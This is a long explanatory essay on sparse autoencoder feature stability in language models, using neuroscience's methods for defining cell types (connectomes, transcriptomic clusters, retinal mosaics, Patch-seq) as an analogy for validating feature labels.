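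The same cell type can be found in two brains even if its number of cells differs. Kenyon cells help flies remember smells. FlyWire has about 2,600 of them on each side of the brain, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Nearly all the extra cells belong to a few of the five main types, one of which is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. Experts recognize these types in both brains, but a rule that strictly required equal numbers could reject them.

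### Mouse and primate clusters

Researchers who cluster cells by gene activity can't compare whole brains neuron by neuron, so they test whether clusters from one dataset predict clusters in another. A common program, MetaNeighbor, hides the labels in one dataset and predicts them from each cell's similarity to labeled cells in other datasets. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that a cell of the right type ranks above a cell of another type. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, which applied the program to neurons, treats 0.5 as guessing and 0.9 or more as extremely high.

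*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* used MetaNeighbor to compare two atlases of the whole mouse brain, which together contain 8.3 million cells and 10,352 clusters. Sets of clusters from one atlas clearly matched sets from the other. But many neuronal clusters were very similar to one another, which makes it harder to match individual clusters across the atlases.

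*Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, a study of five primate species, reports scores for two levels of the tree. It used a stricter version of the test, which compares the best match only with the second best. The 24 subclasses scored 0.96 within a species and 0.93 between species. Clusters of neurons scored 0.93 within a species. Between species, clusters of all kinds averaged only 0.76, and several similar clusters often matched one another. Zeng had already noted that biologists can often match cell types between related species only at a coarse level. The finer clusters may still be real, since species can differ in them.

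A high score also doesn't show that there is a gap between two clusters. Suppose a gene's activity varies evenly from 0 to 60, as in the earlier example, and an analyst cuts the cells into three equal clusters. In a new animal, cells with activity between 0 and 20 will resemble the lowest cluster more than the other two, so the clusters will replicate well even though the analyst chose where to cut.

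### How many features return

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 7 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 7 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires. They counted a feature as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

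Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia 160M, and the two shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages would activate it. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A label can therefore describe a feature well even if another training run would not produce that feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but do not give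 a complete list of the features the network truly uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each individual feature reappears in other SAEs, which a single overall percentage does not show. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature with a match in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 76/95, or 0.8.

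The rates averaged about 0.75, but their distribution had two peaks. The team called features stable if they returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they returned in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the rest were spread between these cutoffs.

An average rate of 0.75 means that two of these SAEs share about 75% of their features, far more than Paulo and Belrose found. The pairing method does not explain the difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing. However, they used smaller dictionaries and a different model, and they compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree. A reappearance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings and matching rule.

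### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by masking them, or setting their activations to zero before the SAE rebuilds the network's activations. Unstable features fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction, while masking the stable ones worsened it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the team replaced its activations with the masked reconstructions.

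Stable and unstable features also had different labels. Among features whose labels predicted their firing well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the labels, a language model distinguished stable from unstable features 88% of the time.

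A label such as "deception" resembles the labels of the stable features more closely, but this is weak evidence that any one feature is stable. The masking test also provides limited reassurance, because it measures average effects on ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in a million would barely affect the average even if it were very important on that token. Researchers looking for rare and dangerous behavior therefore can't assume that an unstable feature is safe to ignore.

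### Different features for the same plane

Unstable features could be noise, or different descriptions of the same thing. For example, part of a network's activity might lie in a plane, with directions named like the hours on a clock. One SAE has features that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another has features that point to 2, 6 and 10. The first SAE represents an activation of length 1 toward 12 with its 12 o'clock feature at strength 1. The second represents it with its 10 and 2 o'clock features, each at strength 1, because each contributes half the length toward 12 and their sideways parts cancel.

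Both SAEs can describe every point in the plane exactly. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. This is basis ambiguity, in which several sets of directions describe the same region equally well and the seed determines which set an SAE learns. Neither SAE has an advantage if activations are spread evenly around the clock, but if most pointed to 12, 4 or 8, the first SAE would need fewer active features and training should favor it.

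Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and the part they occupied in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They also built artificial data with 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 under nearly every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

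The region that recurs in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the activations have, or several hundred, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Finding the region again therefore reveals little about what any one feature represents. The team also cautions that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature. Where it does, a label for a single feature describes a direction that one SAE happened to learn, and a label for the whole region would be more likely to apply to another SAE.

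### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to check a label takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each setting, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both SAEs trained with the other seeds.

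About 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token (k = 64), compared with 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. More than two-thirds of the features at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. The model's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 features per token has a lot of freedom in how it combines them.

Paulo and Belrose also found that a higher k makes features less stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Peng and colleagues, however, restored a broad feature's missing cases by allowing more features to be active. A larger k may therefore reduce absorption while making the dictionary depend more on the seed.

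Lim and colleagues predicted feature stability using six measurements from one SAE, including how often each feature fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Together, the measurements achieved an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable. The team had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for an SAE to learn different directions.

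Stable features and their matches seem to be the same features, even in crowded regions. An SAE with many features in one region is likely to have one that points roughly the right way by chance, so the team compared when matched features fired. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This result does not conflict with basis ambiguity, which concerns the features that fail to match.

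A predictor trained on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors trained on those models did. It did worse than chance on GPT-2 until the team rescaled the measurements for that model, and then it scored 0.772. Researchers could use such a predictor to choose which labels to check with more seeds, but it should not replace that check.

### Training for stability

More training makes features more stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens in the main GPT-2 setup, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained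 on 500 million, but only 17% of its features closely matched features in that SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction quality is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features have settled.

Looser matches can be misleading. In one example, Ghosh and colleagues paired two features with a similarity of around 0.5, one labeled as medical words and the other as mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three examples, the paired features have the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so a shared starting point may account for some of the agreement.

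The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, including JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
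| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is by far the most stable but reconstructs least accurately. A JumpReLU SAE reconstructs as accurately as a top-k SAE and has a third as many unstable features, so researchers don't always have to give up reconstruction accuracy for stability.

Other researchers have changed the training. In a standard SAE, the weights that detect a feature can drift away from the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the inner product of the two to equal 1. On Gemma 2 2B, this constraint made SAEs with different seeds more alike throughout training and generally improved reconstruction.

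Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead penalized large weights in SAEs trained on Pythia 70M. The share of working features that closely matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also made about 90% of the features inactive, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of matching features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they have not yet compared their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

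A third approach is to select features that have already recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This is useful for anyone who wants lasting labels, but the features' high reappearance rates are not new evidence that they are real, because the team selected them for recurring.

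### Agreement from a shared start

Some reported gains in stability come from starting every run with the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require each feature to be close to a weighted average of typical activations. These typical activations are found with k-means, and every run starts from the same set. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the dictionaries are therefore identical before training. If they are still similar afterward, training may simply not have changed them much.

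Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same k-means start. On Pythia 160M, the distance between two runs of this SAE was 0.112, where 0 means identical dictionaries. The distance was 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. With the k-means start, runs therefore agreed more without the archetypal constraint than with it.

They then started the archetypal SAEs from different points. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. They tested only a few settings, and the constraint may help in others. But their distinction between agreement at the end of training and convergence from different starting points applies to any claim that a method makes features stable.

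Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with cosine similarity, the usual measure of how similar two features are. If a network's activations all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, features near the average activation will have high cosine similarity, whatever their differences. On Pythia, the k-means centers had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 to one another. This fell to almost zero after they subtracted the average activation.

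Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match features between layers. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their own SAEs from different starting weights but on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the data order probably makes features easier to match. The published shares of stable features may therefore be too high.

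### The fly definition applied to features

Researchers could adapt Schlegel and colleagues' definition to features by training at least three SAEs from different initializations and clustering all their features together. A feature type would be a group whose members are each more similar to features in the other SAEs than to any other feature in their own SAE. Each SAE would have to contribute about the same number of members.

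This definition would keep most of the stable features, and some that a fixed threshold rejects. Suppose a feature has a similarity of only 0.6 to its counterparts but is unlike anything else in its own dictionary. It would fail a threshold of 0.7 but meet the fly definition. A split that occurs under only one seed would be doubtful under this definition, for example if one SAE has separate features for river banks and investment banks while the others have a single feature for "bank".

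Basis ambiguity would make it unclear which features to pair. On the clock face, the rule could pair 12 with 2, 4 with 6 and 8 with 10, but it could equally well pair 12 with 10. More SAEs, with features at other angles, would fill in the circle and leave no natural place to divide it, much like the chains of similar neurons in the fly. The group that recurs across SAEs would then be the whole plane, with three features from each SAE.

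The definition would discard the Supreme Court feature and many others that appear under only some seeds. A feature with a reappearance rate of 0.6 has a 36% chance of appearing in both of two other SAEs. In flies, a type's absence from a connectome is fairly strong evidence against it, because a connectome includes nearly every neuron. An SAE has room for only some of what a network represents, and luck may partly determine which rare items it includes. Researchers should therefore treat a discarded feature as unconfirmed rather than unreal, and use many seeds before rejecting a rare one.

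### Groups that recur for the wrong reason

A method can also make the same mistake every time. If someone cuts a bell curve at its median and repeats this with a new sample, the cut will fall in nearly the same place, even though there is only one group. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about clustering. Choosing the number of clusters that gives the most repeatable result often finds the true number, provided the clusters are well separated and the algorithm is suitably initialized. With too few clusters, the result may be stable or unstable.

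SAEs have a known bias of this kind. Dorrell showed that the standard penalty rewards feature absorption. Every run uses the same penalty, whatever its seed, so a feature for words beginning with S could appear in every run and fail to activate on "short" each time. Standard SAEs, which use this penalty, were also the most stable in the comparison on GPT-2, but that stability does not make their features more accurate.

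But bias can't fully explain recurrence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many labels still scored well. Recurrence therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and checking for it can reveal a failure that label scores don't detect.

The closest counterpart to a second fly would be a second language model, trained from scratch with a new seed. A feature that also appeared in that model would be less likely to be an accident of one network. Lim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Michael Lan and colleagues, who found that different language models have similar feature spaces, especially in the middle layers. This evidence concerns whole dictionaries, so a researcher claiming that language models generally learn "deception" as a category would need to match that particular feature across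 models.

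## Evidence from a second, independent measurement

If a method of classification makes the same mistake every time, repeating it won't reveal the mistake. A different kind of measurement can, if it played no part in forming the groups and could have contradicted them. Neuroscientists have settled more disputes about cell types this way than in any other. A neuron's gene activity, shape, electrical behavior and position are separate facts about it, so researchers who group neurons by one can check the groups against the others.

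A second test adds less the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose two tests each accept one in five of the groups that are not real. If their errors are unrelated, one unreal group in 25 passes both tests. If they are wrong about the same groups, one in five still passes both.

### Agreement in the retina

Several kinds of measurement divide the neurons of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, into largely the same types. Rods and cones detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibers run to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells make sideways connections. Masland (2012), in *The Neuronal Organization of the Retina*, counted more than 60 types of neuron in the mammalian retina, with about 12 parallel streams of information leaving the rods and cones and roughly 20 encodings of the scene going to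 the brain. Keeley, Eglen and Reese (2020), in *From random to regular*, put the total number of types at perhaps a hundred.

The bipolar cells that serve cones are a good example of different measurements agreeing on cell types. Different types end at different depths in the retina, which limits the cells they can connect to. They also differ in the number and arrangement of their synapses, with no intermediate forms, and each type has its own set of receptors and calcium-binding proteins. A biologist could sort the cells by any one of these properties and check the result against the others.

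Shape alone is a weaker guide to cell type. In *Diversity of Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, Kong, Fish and colleagues used k-means to sort 219 ganglion cells by 26 measures of shape, and their subtitle mentions the "limits" of doing so. If there are about 20 types, the sample averages about 11 cells per type, which is few for telling similar types apart.

Position provides a very different kind of check. Many retinal neurons sit apart from others of their own type, which spreads each type fairly evenly across the retina. Researchers often measure this with the regularity index, the average distance from a cell to its nearest neighbor of the same type divided by the standard deviation of those distances. If the average is 50 micrometers and the standard deviation is 10, the index is 5. Randomly scattered points have an index of about 1.9.

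The index falls when researchers pool two types. Cats have two kinds of alpha ganglion cell, ON cells that respond to light getting brighter and OFF cells that respond to it getting darker. Keeley and colleagues report an index of about 4.6 for each kind and 2.4 for both together. For beta ganglion cells, pooling lowers the index from 5.3 to 2.7. The spacing supports dividing the cells by light response, because it looks much less orderly when the two kinds are lumped together.

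Pooling has this effect because, in nearly all the pairs of types that researchers have tested, the positions of one type are independent of those of the other, except that two cell bodies can't be in the same place. *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata* (Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay, 2024) describes part of the mechanism in two types of amacrine cell in mice. During development, the branches of each cell repel the cell bodies of neighbors of the same type. The difference between these two types therefore affects how the retina grows, whether or not anyone classifies the cells.

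Spacing is easy to misread, though. Cell bodies take up room, so even cells placed at random can look orderly if they are crowded. In one simulation, 209 randomly placed cones had an index of 4.4 just because they could not overlap. Researchers had called AII amacrine cells regular because their indices were between 2.7 and 5.0. But when Keeley and colleagues simulated random arrangements of cells with the same size and density, the real cells' indices fell within the simulated range in mice, bats, rabbits and monkeys. *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina* (2022) reports the same for rats.

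AII cells are a well-established type on other grounds, so random spacing does not rule out a single type. Cells can also avoid one another without forming an orderly pattern. Dopamine-producing amacrine cells rarely lie close together, but there are only about 40 per square millimeter, and their arrangement looks random to the eye. Keeley and colleagues think researchers should decide whether a population is a single type without relying on its pattern.

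### Three measurements from one cell

Researchers studying the cortex long had to compare the genes active in some cells with the shapes of others. Patch-seq lets them measure gene activity, electrical behavior and shape in the same cell. A researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron in a slice of living brain tissue, injects current and records the response. Meanwhile, a marker molecule spreads from the pipette into the cell's branches. The researcher then sucks out some of the cell's contents to sequence the RNA, and later stains the slice to trace the cell's shape.

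Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, recorded from more than 2,000 neurons. They sequenced 1,329 of these neurons, from 266 mice, and traced the shapes of 646. A companion project had already defined 90 types of neuron in the motor cortex from the gene activity of other cells. The team used gene activity alone to assign 1,227 of its neurons to 77 of these types, so shape and electrical behavior could provide an independent check on the types.

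The measurements agreed well at the level of families, the broad groups that taxonomies call subclasses. When a program guessed each cell's family from the ten cells most like it in electrical behavior, it was usually right, although it often confused two families of excitatory cell. Families were easiest to tell apart when the team combined electrical behavior with shape, so the two carried partly different information.

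Within families, most types blended into one another. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, types that differed more in gene activity also tended to differ more in electrical behavior, with a correlation of 0.60. In one family, the speed at which a cell's voltage responds to current changed gradually across the range of gene activity. In another family, small bushy cells, wide cells and tall cells lay at different corners of the map of gene activity, with intermediate shapes between them.

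Position in the cortex followed the same pattern. In the largest family of excitatory cells, the more two types differed in gene activity, the further apart they lay in depth, with a correlation of 0.70. Studies that image RNA in intact brain slices found this relationship too. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex by MERFISH*, which covers about 300,000 cells, describes this family as a largely continuous gradient. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, which covers the whole brain, reports a correlation of 0.80 between a cell's depth and its place on the gradient.

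Scala and colleagues thought the tree of cortical cell types was less like an olive tree, whose leaves are small and numerous, than like a banana tree, which has only a few big ones. Each leaf is a family, and cells vary continuously within it. They could not rule out that some of the variation came from the difficulty of the method or from a cell's exact location. Most recordings were made at room temperature, but the gradients remained when they repeated some at body temperature. Chandelier cells, which connect to the point where another neuron's output fiber begins, were among the exceptions. They stood apart in gene activity, and at least one of their types was very uniform in shape and electrical behavior.

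Two measurements can therefore put cells in the same order without showing the same divisions between them. In the earlier example, a gene's activity varies evenly from 0 to 60. If firing rate rises in step with it, an analyst could cut the cells into 3 groups or 20, and the average firing rate would differ between every pair of groups. Those differences would confirm that the scale is real, but they wouldn't support either set of boundaries. Firing rate would support a boundary only if it changed more sharply there than elsewhere.

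### Where two classifications meet

In a second Patch-seq study, Gouwens and colleagues (2020) recorded from inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex and grouped them by gene activity, shape and electrical behavior together. Thirteen of the resulting joint types are somatostatin cells. Agmon and Barth matched these 13 types to the ten supertypes of neocortical somatostatin cell in an earlier taxonomy based on gene activity.

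| Supertypes | Matching joint types |
|---|---|
| Chodl, Mme, Etv1, Nmbr, Nts | One each |
| Calb2, Hpse, Crh | Two each |
| Myh8, Syndig1l | One, shared by both |
| None listed | One |

Half of the supertypes match a single joint type, and only one joint type spans two supertypes. Agmon and Barth say this agreement gives them hope that both schemes reflect true groupings, and they use it as part of their case for stopping at the supertype. However, the joint types were themselves partly based on gene activity, so the two classifications were bound to agree to some extent. A harder test would be to group the cells by shape and electrical behavior alone and see whether the supertypes reappeared.

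Three supertypes contain two joint types each, which a splitter could take as support for dividing supertypes further. Depth may explain the division in at least one of them, the Calb2 supertype, whose two joint types seem to lie in different layers of the cortex. Agmon and Barth compare influences such as depth to sun and shade on a plant's leaves.

Scala and colleagues compared the two Patch-seq datasets, found them in good overall agreement, and noted that the visual cortex team had also often seen continuous variation. The disagreement is over how finely to divide the neurons into types. Scala and colleagues are confident only of the families. Agmon and Barth cite Scala and colleagues' doubts about the finest types with approval, but would go one level below the families. Neither group thinks that every cluster is a separate type.

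### When the measurements disagree

Patch-seq can also show that a classification based on genes misses differences between cells. In the hippocampus, inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin come in several shapes. Axo-axonic (or chandelier) cells connect to the start of a neuron's output fiber, basket cells to the region around the cell body, and bistratified cells to more distant branches. The three types also tend to fire at different moments of the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus.

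Que, Lukacsovich and colleagues (2021), in *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus*, recorded from 224 parvalbumin cells and obtained a clear shape and usable RNA from 67. They divided the cells into five types by shape and compared the types on ten electrical properties. None of the 100 comparisons showed a significant difference. Gene activity separated the types little better. A program that used it told parvalbumin cells from somatostatin cells 99.9% of the time, but it told bistratified cells from other parvalbumin cells only 78.4% of the time, and basket cells from the rest only 61.4%.

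A taxonomist who relied on either genes or electrical behavior would probably lump these cells together, even though they connect to different parts of their targets. Some of the genes that guided this wiring may have been active only during brain development, in which case their activity would not show up in an adult cell's RNA. Que and colleagues had only seven axo-axonic cells, so a larger sample might reveal differences they missed. But their results suggest that one measurement should not be treated as the standard for judging the others.

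Harris and colleagues had sequenced cells from the same part of the hippocampus without seeing their shapes, and had divided most parvalbumin cells into two main groups. They suggested that one group was the axo-axonic cells and the other was the basket and bistratified cells. But when Que and colleagues mapped their own cells onto these groups, a cell's shape did not predict its group. The division that Harris and colleagues found may be real, but the names they suggested for the groups may be wrong.

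More thorough sequencing might recover part of the match. Que and colleagues had about 100 times as many reads per cell as the older data, which barely registered some of the genes whose expression differed between shapes. Using 52 such genes, they found one region of the older map that seemed to contain mostly bistratified cells. The border of that region does not follow the boundary between the two original groups.

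### Spacing in the cortex

Francis Crick suggested in 1983 that cell types in the cortex might be spread out evenly, as they are in the retina. *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis* (Wang, Koch and Sümbül, 2024) tested a version of this idea, which Crick and Koch had discussed decades earlier. It used an atlas of the mouse brain that gives the cluster and position of each cell in thin slices to check whether cells in the same cluster tend not to sit close together.

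Their main statistic, the L-function, counts the neighbors around each cell. Let K(r) be the average number of other cells from the same cluster within distance r, divided by the number of such cells per unit of area. Then

L(r) = √(K(r)/π)

If the cells are scattered at random, K(r) is the area of a circle of radius r, so L(r) equals r. Suppose a cluster has 100 cells per square millimeter. A circle of radius 0.05 mm around one of these cells should contain about 0.79 others by chance. If it contains 0.4 on average, L is about 0.036 mm, and a value below 0.05 mm is a sign of avoidance. The team compared the real values with those from simulated patterns.

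Some cells were in the wrong cluster or were recorded in slightly wrong positions, so Wang and colleagues used filters to select the clusters that these errors affected least. All of the inhibitory clusters they studied showed avoidance, as did most of the excitatory ones. When they merged clusters into supertypes and subclasses, the avoidance disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that avoidance could become a gold standard for judging the purity of a cell type.

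This favors the finest level of the taxonomy, which is in doubt under both readings of the Patch-seq data. Cell size can't easily explain the avoidance, because cell bodies from different clusters can't overlap either, so spacing caused by size would remain after the clusters were merged. In macaques, two types of horizontal cell still form a very regular pattern when pooled, and modeling suggests that cell size is the reason. Very local influences on gene activity wouldn't produce avoidance either. If cells ended up in the same cluster because they shared the same surroundings, they should be found next to each other.

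However, a cluster can pass the test even if it is only part of a type. If no two cells of a type are closer than 50 micrometers, randomly splitting them into two false clusters leaves the cells in each cluster at least that far apart, so both clusters pass. Keeley and colleagues describe a supporting analysis of real retinal data, in which the size of the empty zone around each ganglion cell stayed fairly stable until more than half of the cells had been removed. The test is therefore much better at detecting lumping than splitting.

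The comparison with supertypes provides some evidence against splitting. If the algorithm had cut a single type at random into the pieces of a supertype, merging them would restore the original pattern, and the avoidance should be easier to detect with more cells, but the avoidance disappeared. This argument does not work if the algorithm cut the type by depth. The pieces would then be densest in different layers, and merging them could create crowded and empty areas that hide any avoidance between neighbors.

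Uneven density may in fact explain part of the result. Let g be the number of close neighbors that a cell has from its own type, as a share of the number expected by chance. If n types are equally common, evenly mixed and indifferent to one another, the share for the merged group is

1 − (1 − g)/n

With complete avoidance (g = 0), this gives 0.5 for two types and 0.75 to 0.8 for four or five, the average number of clusters in a supertype. Merging types weakens the avoidance but provides more cells to measure it with. Merging n types multiplies both the number of missing close pairs and the random variation in the number of close pairs by n, so the avoidance should be about as detectable as before.

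Its disappearance suggests that the clusters are unevenly mixed, or that cells of different clusters attract each other slightly. Wang and colleagues used a density filter to choose the area for each test, which should reduce the first problem but may not remove it.

A better test for over-splitting would compare sibling clusters, meaning clusters within the same supertype. If two siblings are halves of one type, cells from different siblings should be as unlikely to sit close together as cells from the same sibling. If they are separate types, the positions of cells in one should be independent of those in the other, as is the case for most pairs of retinal types. In the poster summarizing their work, Wang and colleagues report tests of single clusters and of mixtures, but none between siblings. Such a test would have to use areas where both clusters are common, since cells in different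 layers are far apart for other reasons.

Testing many pairs of clusters could also reveal whether the variation is continuous. If it is, cells might avoid one another most when their gene activity is very similar, and less as it diverges. A narrow slice of the continuum would then show avoidance and a broad one would not, as Wang and colleagues found, even without any boundaries. If the types are discrete, avoidance would stop abruptly at the edge of each type. The spacing result is good evidence that differences below the supertype matter in the cortex, but until someone makes this comparison, it does not contradict the banana tree or show that the clusters' edges are in the right places.

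### What counts as independent for a feature

Most checks on a feature's label use the same measurement as the label. Testing a label such as "deception" on new passages helps rule out a chance match, but it still measures only when the feature fires, like sequencing the RNA of more cells from the same cluster. A second sparse autoencoder trained from a different random seed is not fully independent either, because it learns from the same activations under the same penalty.

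A supervised probe, like those that Chanin and colleagues trained to recognize first letters, is more independent, because people decide which examples have the property. It also has no sparsity penalty, so it can reveal cases that a feature leaves out. Their S feature's F1 score of 0.81 may sound like good agreement. But F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires:

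F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature that never fires wrongly but misses 32% of the true cases also scores 0.81. Those misses matter a great deal if someone wants to use the feature as an alarm, so the two shares are more informative than the combined score.

Percent agreement can be even more misleading. If 2% of tokens come from deceptive passages, a feature that never fires agrees with a perfect probe on 98% of tokens. Researchers who report that a feature agrees with a probe should therefore also report how well an uninformative feature with the same firing rate would agree with it.

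A probe can also repeat the feature's mistake. If most of the deceptive examples are crime stories, the probe and the feature may both detect crime, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either detects deception. The same can happen if one language model both labels the feature and decides which examples are deceptive, since any error in how it identifies deception would affect both. People should label at least some of the examples without seeing the feature's activations or name.

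Other ways of decomposing activations have less in common with an SAE than another SAE does, but more than a probe with human labels does. K-means has no sparsity penalty, so a group that both it and an SAE find is unlikely to result from that penalty. But both methods work from distances between activations, so both may pick up large variations that later layers ignore. Disagreement between them is also hard to interpret, because k-means puts each item in one group while an SAE describes it with several features.

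Leask and colleagues found that the pieces from their meta-SAE resemble the features of a small SAE. This evidence has a similar limit, because both methods favor sparse descriptions. It would be stronger if a method that doesn't favor them produced the same pieces.

Even a matching feature in a second language model may not be fully independent evidence. If the two models learned from much of the same text, both could have learned a pattern in it, such as lies and crimes often appearing together. The match also would not show that "deception" is the right name for the feature, just as the gap between two groups of parvalbumin cells did not show which group was axo-axonic.

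The pattern of a feature's firings within a document could serve as a rough counterpart to spacing. An SAE's loss treats each token's activations separately and ignores their order. A feature for deception should stay active, or keep returning, while a character is lying and stop when the character tells the truth. A feature for words such as "lie" and "cheat" would fire on isolated tokens, including those in honest accounts of someone else's lies. The two features might have similar top passages but clearly different firing patterns. The check is not completely independent, because a token's activations carry information about the text before it.

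The sibling test does not carry over directly to SAEs. Two similar SAE features rarely fire on the same token because the sparsity penalty, or the limit on active features, discourages it during training. The fact that they rarely fire together is therefore not evidence of whether they are halves of one feature. Researchers would have to test whether something outside the SAE predicts which of the two fires. For example, they could show people passages that activate each of two features labeled "apology", let them look for a difference, and have them sort new passages by feature.

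If people sort the new passages almost perfectly, the split probably follows a real difference in the text. If they do no better than chance, the split may be arbitrary, although people can miss a real rule. Bricken and colleagues saw no pattern in one of their base64 features until they decoded the strings. Automatically measuring properties such as the text's source, length or spelling could reveal some differences that readers overlook.

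When features lie along a scale, an outside measurement justifies separate labels only if it changes abruptly from one feature to the next. Suppose researchers compared the order of the features that cover Llama's temperature curve with the temperatures mentioned in the text. A close match would be good evidence that the network represents temperature, but it wouldn't show whether to divide the curve into five features or fifty. To justify separate labels for "cool" and "cold", they would need to find some other property, such as the words the model predicts next, that changes abruptly at the boundary between the two features.

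## Evidence from intervention and function

A distinction between two groups of neurons could be real and still make no difference to what the brain does. Researchers can test whether it matters by switching one group on or off while leaving its neighbors alone, or by comparing what the groups do while an animal behaves normally. For Agmon and Barth, the true test of a subtype is its role in the network. They argue that neuron subtypes, like species, must have evolved to do different jobs, because otherwise they would have had no need to diverge. Cells of one subtype should therefore share inputs and outputs, and should be active in similar ways during a given behavior.

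Evolution can also preserve differences that have no function, so a subtype might fail this test and still be distinct. But the test provides information about function that a list of active genes leaves out. Agmon and Barth illustrate this gap with imagined Martian scientists who have sequenced every species on Earth but still can't tell whether leopards eat gazelles or gazelles eat leopards.

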